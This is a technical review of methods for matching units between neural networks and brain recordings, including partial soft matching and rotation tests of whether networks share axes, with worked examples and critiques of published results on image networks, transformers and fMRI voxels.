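Kapoor and colleagues first tried the method on synthetic data with known matches. One population had 120 units and the other 190. The first 100 units in each formed genuine pairs, and the rest were noise. Full soft matching paired noise with noise. Partial matching, with s set by the L-curve rule at 90/190, or about 0.47, discarded the noise units. Including all 100 genuine pairs would have taken s = 100/190, or about 0.53, so the rule was somewhat too strict.

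The next test compared two candidate populations with a reference population of 100 units to see which was more like it. Candidate A contained counterparts of all 100 reference units, plus 60 noise units. Candidate B had 100 units, 80 of which had counterparts in the reference.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Full soft matching | 0.339 | 0.415 |
| Partial soft matching | 0.715 | 0.645 |

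The paper treats A as the correct choice, so it counts full matching as a failure. Whether A is correct depends on what the comparison is for. A shares more units with the reference, but a larger fraction of B's units match it (80%, against 62.5% of A's). Partial matching gives the better answer if the extra units are faulty recording channels, but full matching is reasonable if they are working parts of a network that do something else.

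The brain data came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains brain scans of people looking at thousands of photographs. Its units are voxels, small cubes of brain tissue. Kapoor and colleagues matched the voxels of two people in six parts of the early visual cortex and gradually lowered s. This necessarily raised the score, but the remaining voxels were also more reliable: they responded more consistently when a person saw the same picture again. Reliability was not an input to the matching. The result was the same for a second pair of people.

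A harder test pooled the voxels from two brain areas in each person and measured the fraction of matches that stayed within the same area. The table gives this fraction for five of the 15 combinations and, in brackets, the share of voxels kept. The last column gives the results of a simpler method, which drops voxels with reliability below a fixed threshold of 0.3 and matches the rest.

| Areas pooled | Full soft matching | Partial soft matching | Reliability threshold |
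|---|---|---|---|
| V1d and V2v | 0.881 | 0.971 (71%) | 0.906 (89%) |
| V2d and V3v | 0.833 | 0.971 (42%) | 0.863 (88%) |
| V1v and V1d | 0.839 | 0.905 (76%) | 0.855 (94%) |
| V3v and V3d | 0.814 | 0.822 (99%) | 0.852 (88%) |
| V2d and V3d | 0.638 | 0.643 (99%) | 0.643 (89%) |

Partial matching beat full matching in all 15 combinations, but often by less than 0.01. The simple threshold beat partial matching in eight combinations and tied with it in one. In ten combinations the L-curve rule kept at least 97% of the voxels, which looks like a failure described in the paper, where the rule settles near the end of the range. The large gains over full matching came mostly from the few combinations in which the rule discarded a quarter or more of the voxels. Unlike partial matching, the threshold requires repeated showings of the same pictures.

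Kapoor and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet from different random weights, to rank a layer's units by how well they matched units in the other copy. The brute-force method removes each unit in turn, redoes the whole matching and measures how the score changes. The units that partial matching selected gave almost the same scores as those that brute force selected. A shortcut that ran full matching once and kept the units with the highest correlations did badly.

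This last result is puzzling. The two layers have the same width, so full matching pairs their units one to one, and keeping only the most correlated pairs ought to raise the average. The stated reason is that single correlations miss the global structure of the matching problem, but that doesn't explain why the score would fall. The agreement with brute force is stronger evidence for the method.

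They also generated images to excite particular units as much as possible. For pairs among the best-matched 10%, the images from the two networks looked nearly identical, while for the worst-matched 10% they looked quite different. This check is useful because the matching never used these images, but it relies on looking at a small number of examples.

Finally, they applied a random rotation to one network. Under the arbitrary basis hypothesis, the score should not change, but it fell in every convolutional layer and at every value of s they tried. The advantage of the native axes therefore holds for the best-matched units as well as for the layer as a whole. They tested only one pair of networks.

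### Cost and choice of measure

All these methods start from a table of correlations or distances between units. With M inputs and n units in each layer, filling it takes on the order of Mn² steps. Semi-matching then needs only the best entry in each row. One-to-one matching takes a further n³ steps or so with the algorithm that Williams and colleagues use, and soft matching takes about n³ log n. Doubling the width of a layer thus makes soft matching a little more than eight times as slow. Partial matching costs the same for each value of s, but the L-curve rule needs a run for every value on the curve. Kapoor and colleagues put the brute-force ranking at n⁴ log n. (That counts one matching per unit. The version in their appendix repeats the whole round after each removal, so it costs even more.)

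In convolutional networks, the number of units depends on what we count as a unit. A layer with 384 channels and 13 by 13 positions has 384 units if we count channels, but 64,896 if we count every position in every channel. Williams and colleagues keep the number down by treating each position as an extra input, and Kapoor and colleagues use only the central position of each channel.

None of the measures so far determines which layers to compare. Researchers usually pair each layer with its best match in the other network, so several layers may be paired with the same one. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* instead applies optimal transport a second time, to whole layers. It computes a soft matching between the units of every pair of layers, then finds the soft matching of layers with the lowest total mismatch, giving each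 layer equal weight. For two sizes of the language model Llama-3.2, responses rebuilt from this plan correlated with the real ones at 0.558 on held-out text, compared with 0.505 when each layer used only its single best match. But randomly reassigning the layers in the plan still gave 0.510, so much of the score evidently doesn't depend on finding the right layers.

| Comparison | Suitable measure | Main caution |
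|---|---|---|
| Two layers of equal width | One-to-one matching | Every unit gets a partner, however poor |
| Whether each unit of one layer has a counterpart in another | Semi-matching | Depends on direction and favours wide layers |
| Layers of different widths, or many networks at once | Soft matching | Sensitive to how many copies of a unit each layer has |
| Noisy recordings, or layers that share only some units | Partial soft matching | Scores depend on s, and the triangle inequality fails |
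| Whole networks of different depths | Multi-level optimal transport | A good score doesn't show that the layers correspond |

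## How does the rotation test decide between the hypotheses?

If the best-matched units of two layers have an average correlation of 0.3, their units may partly correspond, or the layers may have such similar geometry that any set of axes would give 0.3. The rotation test distinguishes these cases by rotating one layer's axes and computing the score again. Rotation doesn't change the inputs, the number of axes or the distances between the inputs' activations, so any change in the score comes from the choice of axes.

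In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) make this comparison for single units. They compute each unit's excess correlation, which is its highest correlation with any unit of another model minus its highest correlation with any axis in a randomly rotated version of that model's layers, averaged over four other models. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) uses the same baseline at successive stages of training. Khosla and Williams instead compare whole layers and rotate the axes gradually.

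### The procedure

1. Show both networks the same inputs and record the activation matrices X and Y.
2. Draw a random rotation Q of X's N axes. One way is to fill an N-by-N table with independent Gaussian random numbers, then adjust the columns one after another until they are perpendicular and have length one. If the result includes a reflection, flip the sign of one column. Every rotation is then equally likely.
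3. Form the fractional powers Q^α for values of α from 0 to 1. At α = 0 the axes stay where they are, and at α = 1 they turn all the way.
4. Compute the match between XQ^α and Y with a rotation-sensitive measure such as soft matching, and redo the matching at each value of α.
5. Repeat with new random rotations and plot the average score against α.

Any rotation Q splits the space into separate planes and turns each by its own angle (with an odd number of dimensions, one direction stays fixed). The fractional power Q^α turns each plane by α times that angle. It is computed as Q^α = exp(α log Q), where exp and log are the matrix exponential and logarithm. *Network Dissection* had already used such partial rotations to show that the number of concepts with a matching unit falls gradually as the axes turn.

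The amount of turning is not proportional to α in its effect. In a wide layer, the angles of a random rotation are spread almost evenly between 0 and 180 degrees, and each axis has a share in all the planes. If the units are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between an axis and its original is therefore the average of cos(αθ) over those angles θ, which is sin(πα)/(πα):

| α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
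|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the original axis | 1 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0 |

The curve would barely change before α = 0.1 even for two identical networks, so a flat curve in that range is not evidence that the axes are arbitrary.

### What each hypothesis predicts

Under the arbitrary basis hypothesis, Y is approximately XR, where R is a random rotation with no preferred direction. Rotating X's axes first replaces R with another equally likely rotation. The expected score is therefore the same nonzero value at every α, though the curve for any one pair of networks may still drift up or down by chance.

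Under the convergent basis hypothesis, the score is highest in the native basis (α = 0) and falls towards the level of random axes as α increases to 1. Khosla and Williams count a steady decline as evidence for convergence. The total drop is the native-random gap.

The curve could also rise. In the earlier example, one network has a circle unit and a stripe unit, and the other has units for their sum and difference. Rotating one network's axes by 45 degrees in the right direction would align them exactly with the other's. In a wide layer, though, a random rotation has practically no chance of producing such an alignment.

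Rotation does not seem to lower every score automatically. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) repeated the concept count from *Network Dissection* on three image classifiers. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the count fell as they rotated the axes. It stayed constant in a version trained without the ReLU on the outputs of its residual blocks (the groups of layers whose output the network adds to their input). It rose in ConvNeXt, a design with no activation function at that point. These counts measure interpretability within a network, not agreement between networks. The two networks without the ReLU also started with far fewer concept units, so their counts had less room to fall.

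### Two units and the problem of sign

Suppose X has two uncorrelated units of equal variance, x₁ and x₂, and Y is an exact copy. If we turn X's axes by an angle θ, the new axes are

axis 1 = x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ

axis 2 = −x₁ sin θ + x₂ cos θ

and their correlations with Y's units are:

| | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Axis 1 | cos θ | sin θ |
| Axis 2 | −sin θ | cos θ |

There are only two one-to-one matchings. Pairing axis 1 with y₁ and axis 2 with y₂ gives an average of cos θ. The crossed pairing gives the average of sin θ and −sin θ, which is zero, unless we ignore signs, in which case it gives the size of sin θ. The score is the better of the two:

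| Turn | Signed score | Score if sign is ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 |

At 90 degrees, axis 1 becomes x₂ and axis 2 becomes −x₁. If we ignore sign, the units have swapped places, so the match is perfect. If we keep sign, the crossed pairing has correlations of 1 and −1, which cancel.

Whether to treat a unit and its negative as the same axis depends on the layer. After a ReLU, a unit that responds to stripes is not interchangeable with its negative. Godfrey and colleagues identify the linear maps that can be applied before an activation function and reproduced exactly by another linear map after it. For a ReLU, these maps can only reorder the units and rescale them by positive factors, so they exclude sign flips. The residual stream of a transformer, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, has no activation function of this kind.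 De Varda and colleagues, who study the residual stream, match units by the size of the correlation and then flip the axis if the correlation is negative.

But two units are too few for a useful test. Averaged over all angles, the score is 0.32 if we count signs and 0.90 if we ignore them, so ignoring signs makes even random axes look like an excellent match.

### How well random axes match by chance

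We can work out the chance level for a wider layer in the same way. Let X have N uncorrelated units of equal variance, and let Y again be an exact copy. After a full random rotation, axis j is a weighted sum of the original units, with weights from column j of Q. Because the units are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between axis j and unit i is Qᵢⱼ, so the full table of correlations between units and rotated axes is Q.

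Each row of Q is a random direction in N dimensions. One way to produce such a direction is to draw N independent standard Gaussian numbers and divide them by the length of the whole list, which is close to √N. A typical entry therefore has a size of about 1/√N. The largest of N standard Gaussian numbers, ignoring sign, is about √(2 ln N). If each unit takes its best match regardless of sign, the average correlation is therefore about

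√(2 ln N / N)

The formula gives 0.36 for N = 64 and 0.13 for N = 768, the width of several small language models. It is exact only in the limit of very wide layers and is slightly too high at these sizes, where the true averages are nearer 0.33 and 0.12. Keeping the sign lowers these averages to about 0.29 and 0.11, a much smaller effect than with two units.

A best-match score of 0.3 would therefore be no better than chance in a layer of 64 such units, but well above chance in a layer of 768. Real units are correlated, which raises the chance level, often by a lot.

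Suppose half of every unit's variance comes from one pattern shared by the whole layer, such as the picture's overall contrast, and the other half is unique to that unit. A random axis mixes positive and negative weights, so the shared pattern mostly cancels out in some axes and survives in others. Among 768 random axes, the correlation of each unit's best match then rises from 0.13 to about 0.68. Real layers have many overlapping shared patterns, which no simple formula covers, so measuring the chance level by rotating the layer is safer.

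A common pattern can also make the rotation test misleading. If two networks share only this pattern, and the private halves of their units are unrelated, any unit in one network has a correlation of 0.5 with any unit in the other.

| Way of matching | Native basis | After full rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit takes its best match, sign ignored | 0.5 | about 0.68 |
| One-to-one, signed | 0.5 | about 0 |

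With the first method, rotation raises the score because the best random axes carry the common pattern with less private variation mixed in. With the second, every axis must have a partner, and about half of the random axes respond negatively to the pattern, so the positive and negative correlations cancel. The curve falls steeply even though no unit in one network has its own counterpart in the other. Soft matching with signs works like the second method when the layers are equally wide. In this example, subtracting the layer's average response to each input before the test would remove the problem.

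De Varda and colleagues found a related effect when they compared language models with brain scans. In the late layers of GPT-2 XL, all the units vary in the same direction along a shared pattern. When they kept signs and matched each voxel to its best axis, random axes could match voxels that followed the pattern or its opposite, while native axes could match only voxels that followed the pattern. This penalised the native basis and made one of their two brain results marginal, though that result was clear when they ignored signs.

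### Controls

Choosing the best of many candidates inflates a score even when two networks have nothing in common. On M inputs, two unrelated units typically show a correlation of about 1/√M by accident, and the best of N candidates reaches about √(2 ln N / M), which is 0.16 for 500 inputs and 768 candidates. Choosing partners on one part of the inputs and scoring them on another, as with semi-matching, removes this inflation, because accidental correlations average out to zero on the held-out part. De Varda and colleagues choose partners on 60% of their sentences and score them on a separate 20%. For brain data they hold out whole passages, because neighbouring sentences share content and the scanner signal changes slowly. Held-out scoring does not remove the chance level derived above, because a random axis has a real correlation with the units it mixes, and that correlation persists on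 new inputs.

Extreme activations cause a different problem, because they can make unrelated units look strongly correlated. If two otherwise unrelated units typically give responses of about 1, but both jump to 100 on the same input out of 100, their correlation is about 0.99. Such jumps occur in language models at particular tokens, the words or word fragments that the model reads. De Varda and colleagues found that the first token of a sentence, and the last if it was punctuation or a special token, often produced activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest, which inflated their results. They excluded these tokens before averaging over the sentence. Scoring on held-out sentences alone would not have helped, because those sentences contain the same kinds of token.

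Researchers also need to run the test on untrained networks. If the curve falls just as far for two networks with random weights, the networks' design can explain the fall without any learning. A common pattern could produce this result, since a stronger input can raise many units at once even before training. It also helps to know the raw match between untrained networks, which Brown and colleagues found was higher than the match between trained ones at most of the widths they tried.

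De Varda and colleagues average over ten random rotations at each of eleven values of α, so that one unusual rotation has less effect on the result. They also use a rank correlation to test whether each averaged curve declines, then combine the p-values across models. These combined p-values may be too small. The points on a curve come from the same networks and inputs and from rotations that change smoothly, so a curve that declines by chance will tend to do so across many successive values of α. Their other test avoids this problem by treating each model's native-random gap as a single observation, although the models still aren't fully independent because several belong to the same family.

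Gurnee and colleagues approximate the rotation by multiplying the activations by a matrix of Gaussian random numbers, without making its columns perpendicular. In a layer of 4,096 units, this typically changes the distance between two inputs by only about 1%, apart from an overall change of scale. Each new axis is still a random direction, so the approximation should make little difference to the best match.

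### The optimal rotation as a ceiling

Random axes give a floor for the score. The ceiling is usually below 1 because two networks rarely share their whole geometry, and when they don't, no choice of axes in one can reproduce every unit in the other. De Varda and colleagues estimate the ceiling by searching for the rotation Q* that gives the highest score.

The difficulty is that Q has to remain a rotation throughout the search, while ordinary optimisers adjust each number freely. De Varda and colleagues solve this by writing

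Q = exp(S), where Sᵀ = −S

Any S of this form gives a rotation, because the transpose of exp(S) is exp(−S), which undoes it. S contains a single free number, the angle, when there are two units, and 294,528 when there are 768. The search starts at S = 0, which gives the native basis, and improves the score with Adam, a standard optimiser for training neural networks, over 50 passes through the training inputs. De Varda and colleagues keep the rotation that scores best on a second set of inputs and report its score on a third.

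The separate sets of inputs are essential because the search could easily fit chance patterns in the data. The comparison between models uses 627 sentences, and the search has far more adjustable numbers than training sentences. The search may also stop at a rotation that no small change improves, even though a better one exists. The reported optimum is therefore the best rotation the search found, and the true optimum may score higher.

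The best rotation for Procrustes distance can be computed without a search, using a singular value decomposition (a standard way of factoring a matrix) of XᵀY. But Procrustes distance differs from the score used by de Varda and colleagues. It pairs each axis with exactly one unit and gives more weight to units with large variance, while their score weights all target units equally and lets several of them share an axis.

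Rotating X before the test would change neither the floor nor the ceiling (given enough random draws and a perfect search), because both are already computed over all rotations. Only the native score's position between them depends on X's native axes. Suppose random axes score 0.2, the native axes 0.3 and the optimal axes 0.6. The native axes are then a quarter of the way from arbitrary to as good as possible. If they scored 0.6, no rotation would improve on them, even though the match would be far from perfect.

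### What a falling curve does not show

A falling curve doesn't show that the units are interpretable, since axes can recur without meaning anything to a person. Khosla and Williams note that most hidden units have no identifiable meaning, even though the network depends on them. To test for meaning, a researcher can replace the second network with labels or ratings, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is, and rotate the first network as before. De Varda and colleagues run both versions of the test.

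A falling curve supports only the weak form of the convergent basis hypothesis, because the score can fall steeply even when the networks haven't settled on one unique basis. Suppose Y is an exact copy of X except that half of a random rotation, Q^0.5, separates their axes. With 768 uncorrelated units, the native score is about 0.64 and a further random rotation lowers it to about 0.13, yet a different basis would give a perfect match. The strong form also requires the native score to be close to 1, or close to the ceiling if noise keeps every score below 1.

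The native-random gap, like the matching score, is an average, so it can hide large differences between units. Excess correlations like those of Gurnee and colleagues show these differences because they give a separate gap for each unit.

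## What have rotation tests found in image networks and in brains?

The first unit-by-unit comparisons of image networks came eight years before Khosla and Williams's rotation test. These early comparisons measured how well units in different networks match, but did not test whether random axes would match as well.

### Early matching studies

Li and colleagues compared networks modelled on AlexNet, which have five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5. They recorded every channel's responses to the ImageNet validation photographs, then correlated each unit of one network with each unit in the same layer of another. The share of units with a good partner fell sharply towards the fourth layer:

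| Layer | Units | Share with a partner correlated above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 83% |
| conv2 | 256 | 63% |
| conv3 | 384 | 37% |
| conv4 | 384 | 8% |
| conv5 | 256 | 25% |

Within conv1, the correlations ranged from nearly 1 for the best-matched unit to about 0.3 for the worst. The image patches that excited each unit most looked nearly the same in both networks for the best-matched pairs, but had little in common for the worst-matched pairs. The results hardly changed when Li and colleagues replaced correlation with mutual information, which also picks up nonlinear relationships. Seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 stayed the same.

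The best conv1 matches are far above chance, but the worst are no better than chance, since the best of 96 randomly rotated axes would also correlate with a unit at about 0.3, even if the layer's units were uncorrelated. For the middle layers, we can't tell from these numbers whether a typical match beats a random axis, because correlations among a layer's own units raise the chance level by an unknown amount.

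Li and colleagues also tested whether units without a partner were mixtures of several units in the other network. They fitted a linear map that predicted each unit in one network from all the units in the other, with a penalty that pushed weights to zero. On average, each prediction used 4.7 of the 96 units in conv1 and 2.5 of the 256 in conv2. If one layer were a random rotation of the other, each prediction would need nearly all of the other layer's units. The sparse map was only somewhat less accurate than one fitted without the penalty. In conv1 its error was 0.235, compared with 0.170 for the unpenalised map and about 0.5 for the most heavily penalised maps, which predict almost nothing.

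This is hard to reconcile with an arbitrary rotation of the whole layer, but it allows rotations within small groups of units. When Li and colleagues clustered the conv1 units by their prediction weights, they found groups such as four units in each network that spanned similar four-dimensional spaces. They concluded that networks share many small subspaces but not the basis vectors within them. The sparse-prediction evidence for this covers only the first two layers. From conv3 onwards, the maps predicted poorly even without a penalty, and Li and colleagues could not fully explain why. The fitting may have been the problem, because a moderate penalty improved the predictions, which shouldn't happen if the unrestricted map has converged and isn't overfitting.

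Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, tested more strictly whether networks share subspaces. They trained networks of two common designs, VGG and ResNet, on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each experiment compared five networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Their algorithm takes the same layer from two networks and deletes every unit that cannot be reproduced, within a tolerance ε, by a weighted sum of the other layer's remaining units. It repeats this until there are no more units to delete. The similarity score is the fraction of units left.

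The score was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in deep networks. Layers close to the input or output often scored higher. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the networks having the same inputs and, when accurate, nearly the same outputs. Even in those layers, they found almost no matches between single units or small groups of units.

Subspace matching uses an all-or-nothing criterion, so a layer full of moderately good matches can score zero. At ε = 0.5, for example, a unit is kept only if the other network's units account for at least 75% of its squared activity. A unit whose only match has a correlation of 0.7 would be removed, because that match accounts for only 49%. Each removal also leaves fewer units with which to reproduce the rest. These results may therefore be weaker evidence than they seem against the two hypotheses, both of which assume that the networks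 share a geometry. Wang and colleagues left open whether the networks really differ so much or whether subspace matching is a poor measure of similarity.

Their finding counts against the strong form of the convergent basis hypothesis, which requires nearly identical units. It doesn't bear on the weak form, because a unit can match better than a random axis would and still fail the criterion. The test also couldn't have detected a rotation, because a rotation, like any invertible linear map of a whole layer, leaves the space its units span unchanged.

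### Rotation tests on small images

Khosla and Williams supplied the missing baseline with their rotation test, which they ran on three kinds of pair, each at an early and a late convolutional layer.

The first pair was two copies of ResNet20, a 20-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10 starting from different random weights. In both layers, the soft matching score was highest in the native basis and fell gradually with more rotation, as the convergent basis hypothesis predicts.

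The second comparison was between ResNet20 and VGG16, which differ in depth and layer width. The score again fell with rotation. This result makes it less likely that two copies of the same design share axes because of some peculiarity of that design.

In the third comparison, one network was trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on CIFAR-100, whose 100 object classes don't overlap with CIFAR-10's. The curves had the same shape, so networks don't need to learn the same classes to develop related axes. They may still need similar images, because both datasets consist of small photographs of everyday things. All the networks in the three comparisons were convolutional image classifiers, so the results don't show how much of the agreement comes from the images and how much from the networks' design.

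Khosla and Williams plotted the curves but did not tabulate them, so their experiment is better evidence that the native axes have an advantage than of how large it is.

They also did not run the test on untrained networks, so the curves could fall just because of a pattern common to all the units, such as a stronger response to high-contrast pictures. The image patches of Li and colleagues are some indirect evidence against this. If units in different networks correlated only because they all followed contrast, we would not expect the best-matched pairs to respond most strongly to nearly the same patches. But those were different networks, and an untrained control would be a more direct test.

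### Larger networks, layer by layer

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) measured the effect in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*. Kapoor also led the 2026 work on partial soft matching, but "Kapoor and colleagues" below means the 2025 team. They trained two copies each of ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19 from different random weights, once on ImageNet and once on CIFAR-100. For every convolutional layer, they computed the one-to-one matching score in the native basis, then applied a random rotation to one network and computed the score again. They did not test partial rotations, so each layer has two scores, not a curve across degrees of rotation.

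The table gives the lowest and highest scores across each network's layers, which may come from different layers in the native and rotated bases. The paper's percentages go up to 202%, so they must be relative to the rotated score, which is lower. The last column converts them to a share of the native score.

| Training images | Network | Native score | Rotated score | Smallest and largest drop |
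|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 | 9% and 67% |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 | 3% and 64% |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 | 18% and 45% |
| ImageNet | VGG19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 | 30% and 47% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.22 to 0.69 | 6% and 34% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet50 | 0.25 to 0.83 | 0.24 to 0.83 | −3% and 26% |
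| CIFAR-100 | VGG16 | 0.28 to 0.77 | 0.24 to 0.66 | 5% and 39% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG19 | 0.27 to 0.76 | 0.23 to 0.68 | 2% and 26% |

On ImageNet, the native axes matched better than randomly rotated axes in every convolutional layer of all four designs. On CIFAR-100 there was at least one exception, a ResNet50 layer in which the rotated axes matched slightly better (the −3% in the table). Taken literally, the arbitrary basis hypothesis is therefore very probably false for these networks.

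The size of the advantage varies by layer. In some layers the native axes match hardly better than random ones, while in others rotation removes two thirds of the match. Some rotated layers still scored above 0.7, although chance for 64 uncorrelated units is about 0.3. Presumably a few broad patterns account for most of the variation in those layers, so almost any axis picks them up.

The data also count against the strong form of the convergent basis hypothesis. Kapoor and colleagues scored each pair of layers in three ways, using the best matching of units, the best rotation and the best linear map. The best rotation always scores at least as high as the best matching on the inputs used for fitting, but here it also scored higher on held-out pictures. So the networks share some geometry that matching their units doesn't capture. A general linear map scored only slightly higher than a rotation.

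The scores came from the response at the centre of the picture. The results stayed almost the same with a random position instead, and with rank correlations, which are less sensitive to extreme values.

The comparison with untrained networks is less conclusive. Kapoor and colleagues report that all three scores were higher after training than before. The average score for the best rotation rose by 145% in the first half of the layers and by 494% in the second half, though in the very first layers it barely changed and sometimes fell. Brown and colleagues found the opposite for matched units in most of their networks. More importantly, Kapoor and colleagues compared the scores, not the native-random gaps. They report no rotation of the untrained networks, so the data don't show how much of the native advantage existed before training.

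### Networks without labels and vision transformers

All the networks so far learned from labelled pictures. To test whether shared axes depend on labels, Kapoor and colleagues trained two copies of ResNet50 with Momentum Contrast, which trains a network to recognise differently altered versions of the same picture without using labels. A random rotation reduced the average matching score across layers by about 15%. Labels are therefore not necessary for shared axes, although the effect is modest and comes from one pair of networks.

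Vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them with the design behind most language models, gave a different result. Kapoor and colleagues trained copies of a standard version, ViT-B/16, on ImageNet and on CIFAR-100. They analysed the "class token", an extra vector that gathers information from all the patches as it passes through the layers. Rotating its axes made no statistically detectable difference to the score for either dataset, even though the networks shared much of their geometry.

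The transformer result is the clearest support for the arbitrary basis hypothesis among these experiments. It also makes the results for convolutional networks more convincing, because it shows that a random rotation doesn't always lower the matching score between trained networks. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the transformers lack shared axes because they don't use ReLUs.

The null result, however, covers only one vector in one design, which was trained for 25 epochs (passes through the training images), while the convolutional networks were trained for 80 or 100. The test could also miss a small advantage for the native axes, because it includes only about a dozen layers and random axes already match fairly well.

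### Depth, training time and unfamiliar pictures

In all four convolutional designs, the match between networks declined with depth. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that early layers capture edges, corners and contrast, which any image network needs, while later layers are more sensitive to the details of training. They write that alignment stays above 0.5 even in deep layers, but this can't be true of unit matching, whose lowest scores on ImageNet were between 0.20 and 0.29.

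The earlier studies found a somewhat different pattern. Li and colleagues found that matching partly recovered in conv5, and Wang and colleagues found a partial recovery near the output of some networks. In all three studies, the middle layers match less well than the first ones.

Two networks may match less well in deep layers because they have less geometry in common there, which lowers both the native and the rotated score. A lower match therefore doesn't show that the axes are more arbitrary, since the native-random gap could shrink, stay the same or grow. The ranges in the table don't show which of these happens, because they don't identify the layers with the large drops.

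Unit matching does pick out corresponding layers, though. Kapoor and colleagues compared every layer of one network with every layer of another and found that layers at similar relative depths matched best, even between different designs. Kornblith and colleagues had shown something similar for networks of one design with CKA, which ignores rotation. The unit-matching result shows that the correspondence also appears with a measure that is sensitive to rotation.

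Kapoor and colleagues then followed pairs of networks through the first ten epochs of training. Most of the alignment appeared within the first epoch, well before the networks reached their best accuracy. The same was true when they compared partly trained networks with a fully trained one. They argue that the statistics of the images and the design of the networks drive convergence, rather than the final solution to the task. This challenges the contravariance principle, which Yamins and Nayebi set out to formalise. The principle holds that hard tasks make networks similar because those tasks have few solutions.

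The challenge is weaker than it looks because one epoch of ImageNet contains more than a million labelled pictures, so the task has already influenced the network heavily by the end of it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know when in the first epoch the networks converge. Their stronger evidence is that the networks trained without labels also converged mostly in the first epoch.

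Kapoor and colleagues computed the training curves with the Procrustes score, which ignores rotation, so the curves don't measure whether the axes match. The units might develop matching roles in the first epoch, along with the geometry, or only much later. Repeating the rotation test at each checkpoint would show when this happens.

The same limitation applies to their experiment with unfamiliar pictures. They showed the ImageNet networks 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, images with inverted colours and images in which an object's texture conflicts with its shape. Early layers were about as similar across networks as they were on ordinary photographs, but later layers diverged. The later layers were more similar on the sets that the networks classified more accurately.

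A rotation test on such pictures would be a strict check on convergence. Suppose a unit in one network responds to grass and a unit in another responds to the colour green. Their responses to ordinary photographs will correlate strongly, so the units will look like counterparts. When the colours are inverted, the two units will respond to different pictures. Matching units on photographs and scoring them on altered pictures would therefore distinguish units that detect the same thing from units that only tend to respond together.

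### Comparing networks with brain scans

The early layers of trained image networks contain edge detectors much like the neurons in the primary visual cortex, as Yamins and Nayebi point out. This is a famous example of convergence between networks and brains. For areas deeper in the brain, researchers have mostly relied on linear predictivity, which does not depend on how the network's axes are rotated.

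Khosla and Williams suspected that linear predictivity was too permissive a measure. Networks trained to recognise objects are good at predicting activity in the ventral visual stream, which supports object recognition. But other researchers had found that these networks also predict the dorsal and lateral streams, which neuroscientists associate with tasks such as guiding actions and perceiving other people. Vision transformers also predicted brain responses as well as convolutional networks did, even though the design of convolutional networks was partly inspired by biology. Either all these networks are equally good models of all three streams, or linear predictivity doesn't distinguish better models from worse ones.

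Khosla and Williams used brain scans from the Natural Scenes Dataset of four participants who had each seen the same 1,000 pictures three times. They compared the scans with the second-to-last layer of four networks trained on ImageNet. Two were convolutional (AlexNet and ResNet50), one was a vision transformer and one was a hybrid that fed responses from the intermediate layers of a ResNet50 into a transformer. To measure linear predictivity, they fitted weights on 70% of the data, used 10% to set the penalty on large weights and tested on the remaining 20%.

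Linear predictivity barely distinguished among the four networks or the three streams. Soft matching, however, ranked the convolutional networks above the transformers as models of the ventral stream, and it matched all four networks better to the ventral stream than to the other two.

Khosla and Williams note that these conclusions fit the usual understanding of the networks and the brain. That is some evidence for the measure, but a measure can also separate models for the wrong reasons. Soft matching gives every unit equal weight, so a layer with many units irrelevant to the brain scores badly. Linear predictivity does not penalise such units, because the fit can give them a weight of zero. The transformers may have scored lower because less of their layer was relevant or because they shared less geometry with the brain, rather than because their axes matched the brain's less well.

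Rotating each network's axes would distinguish these explanations. If the convolutional networks' advantage came from their axes, it should mostly disappear after a random rotation. Untrained networks would also be a useful control, since Yamins and Nayebi note that such networks often predict brain responses well above chance, though usually worse than trained ones.

### Shared axes across people

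Kapoor and colleagues applied their three scores to pairs of people, using the same four participants and 1,000 pictures. They compared five parts of the visual system, from the primary visual cortex (V1) through V2, V3 and V4 to the high-level ventral stream. As in the networks, alignment declined from the early areas to the later ones. But in the brain data, soft matching scored almost as high as the best rotation. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the voxels of different people are already closely aligned, so rotation can improve the match only slightly.

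The small difference could also have other causes. A general linear map did much better than a rotation in the brain data, but not in the networks, so coming close to the best rotation is less impressive for the brain data. The participants also had different numbers of voxels, so the soft matching plan predicted some voxels from a blend of several others, which averages out some of the measurement noise.

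Voxel axes are also hard to interpret because each voxel pools the activity of a very large number of neurons. In early visual areas, neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring parts of the view, and this map has much the same layout in everyone. Two people's voxels can therefore match because they cover the same part of the picture, even if the neurons inside them have quite different tuning. The axes would really correspond, but because of the layout of the cortex rather than what single neurons have learned to detect.

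Khosla and colleagues have made the broadest claim about brains. They looked for shared axes in several types of neural data from different brain systems, and in convolutional networks trained on natural sensory stimuli. They report that axes are consistent between individuals, between networks with different designs and learning objectives, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same kind of sensory input. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the network results concern second-to-last layers, so they complement the layer-by-layer tests.

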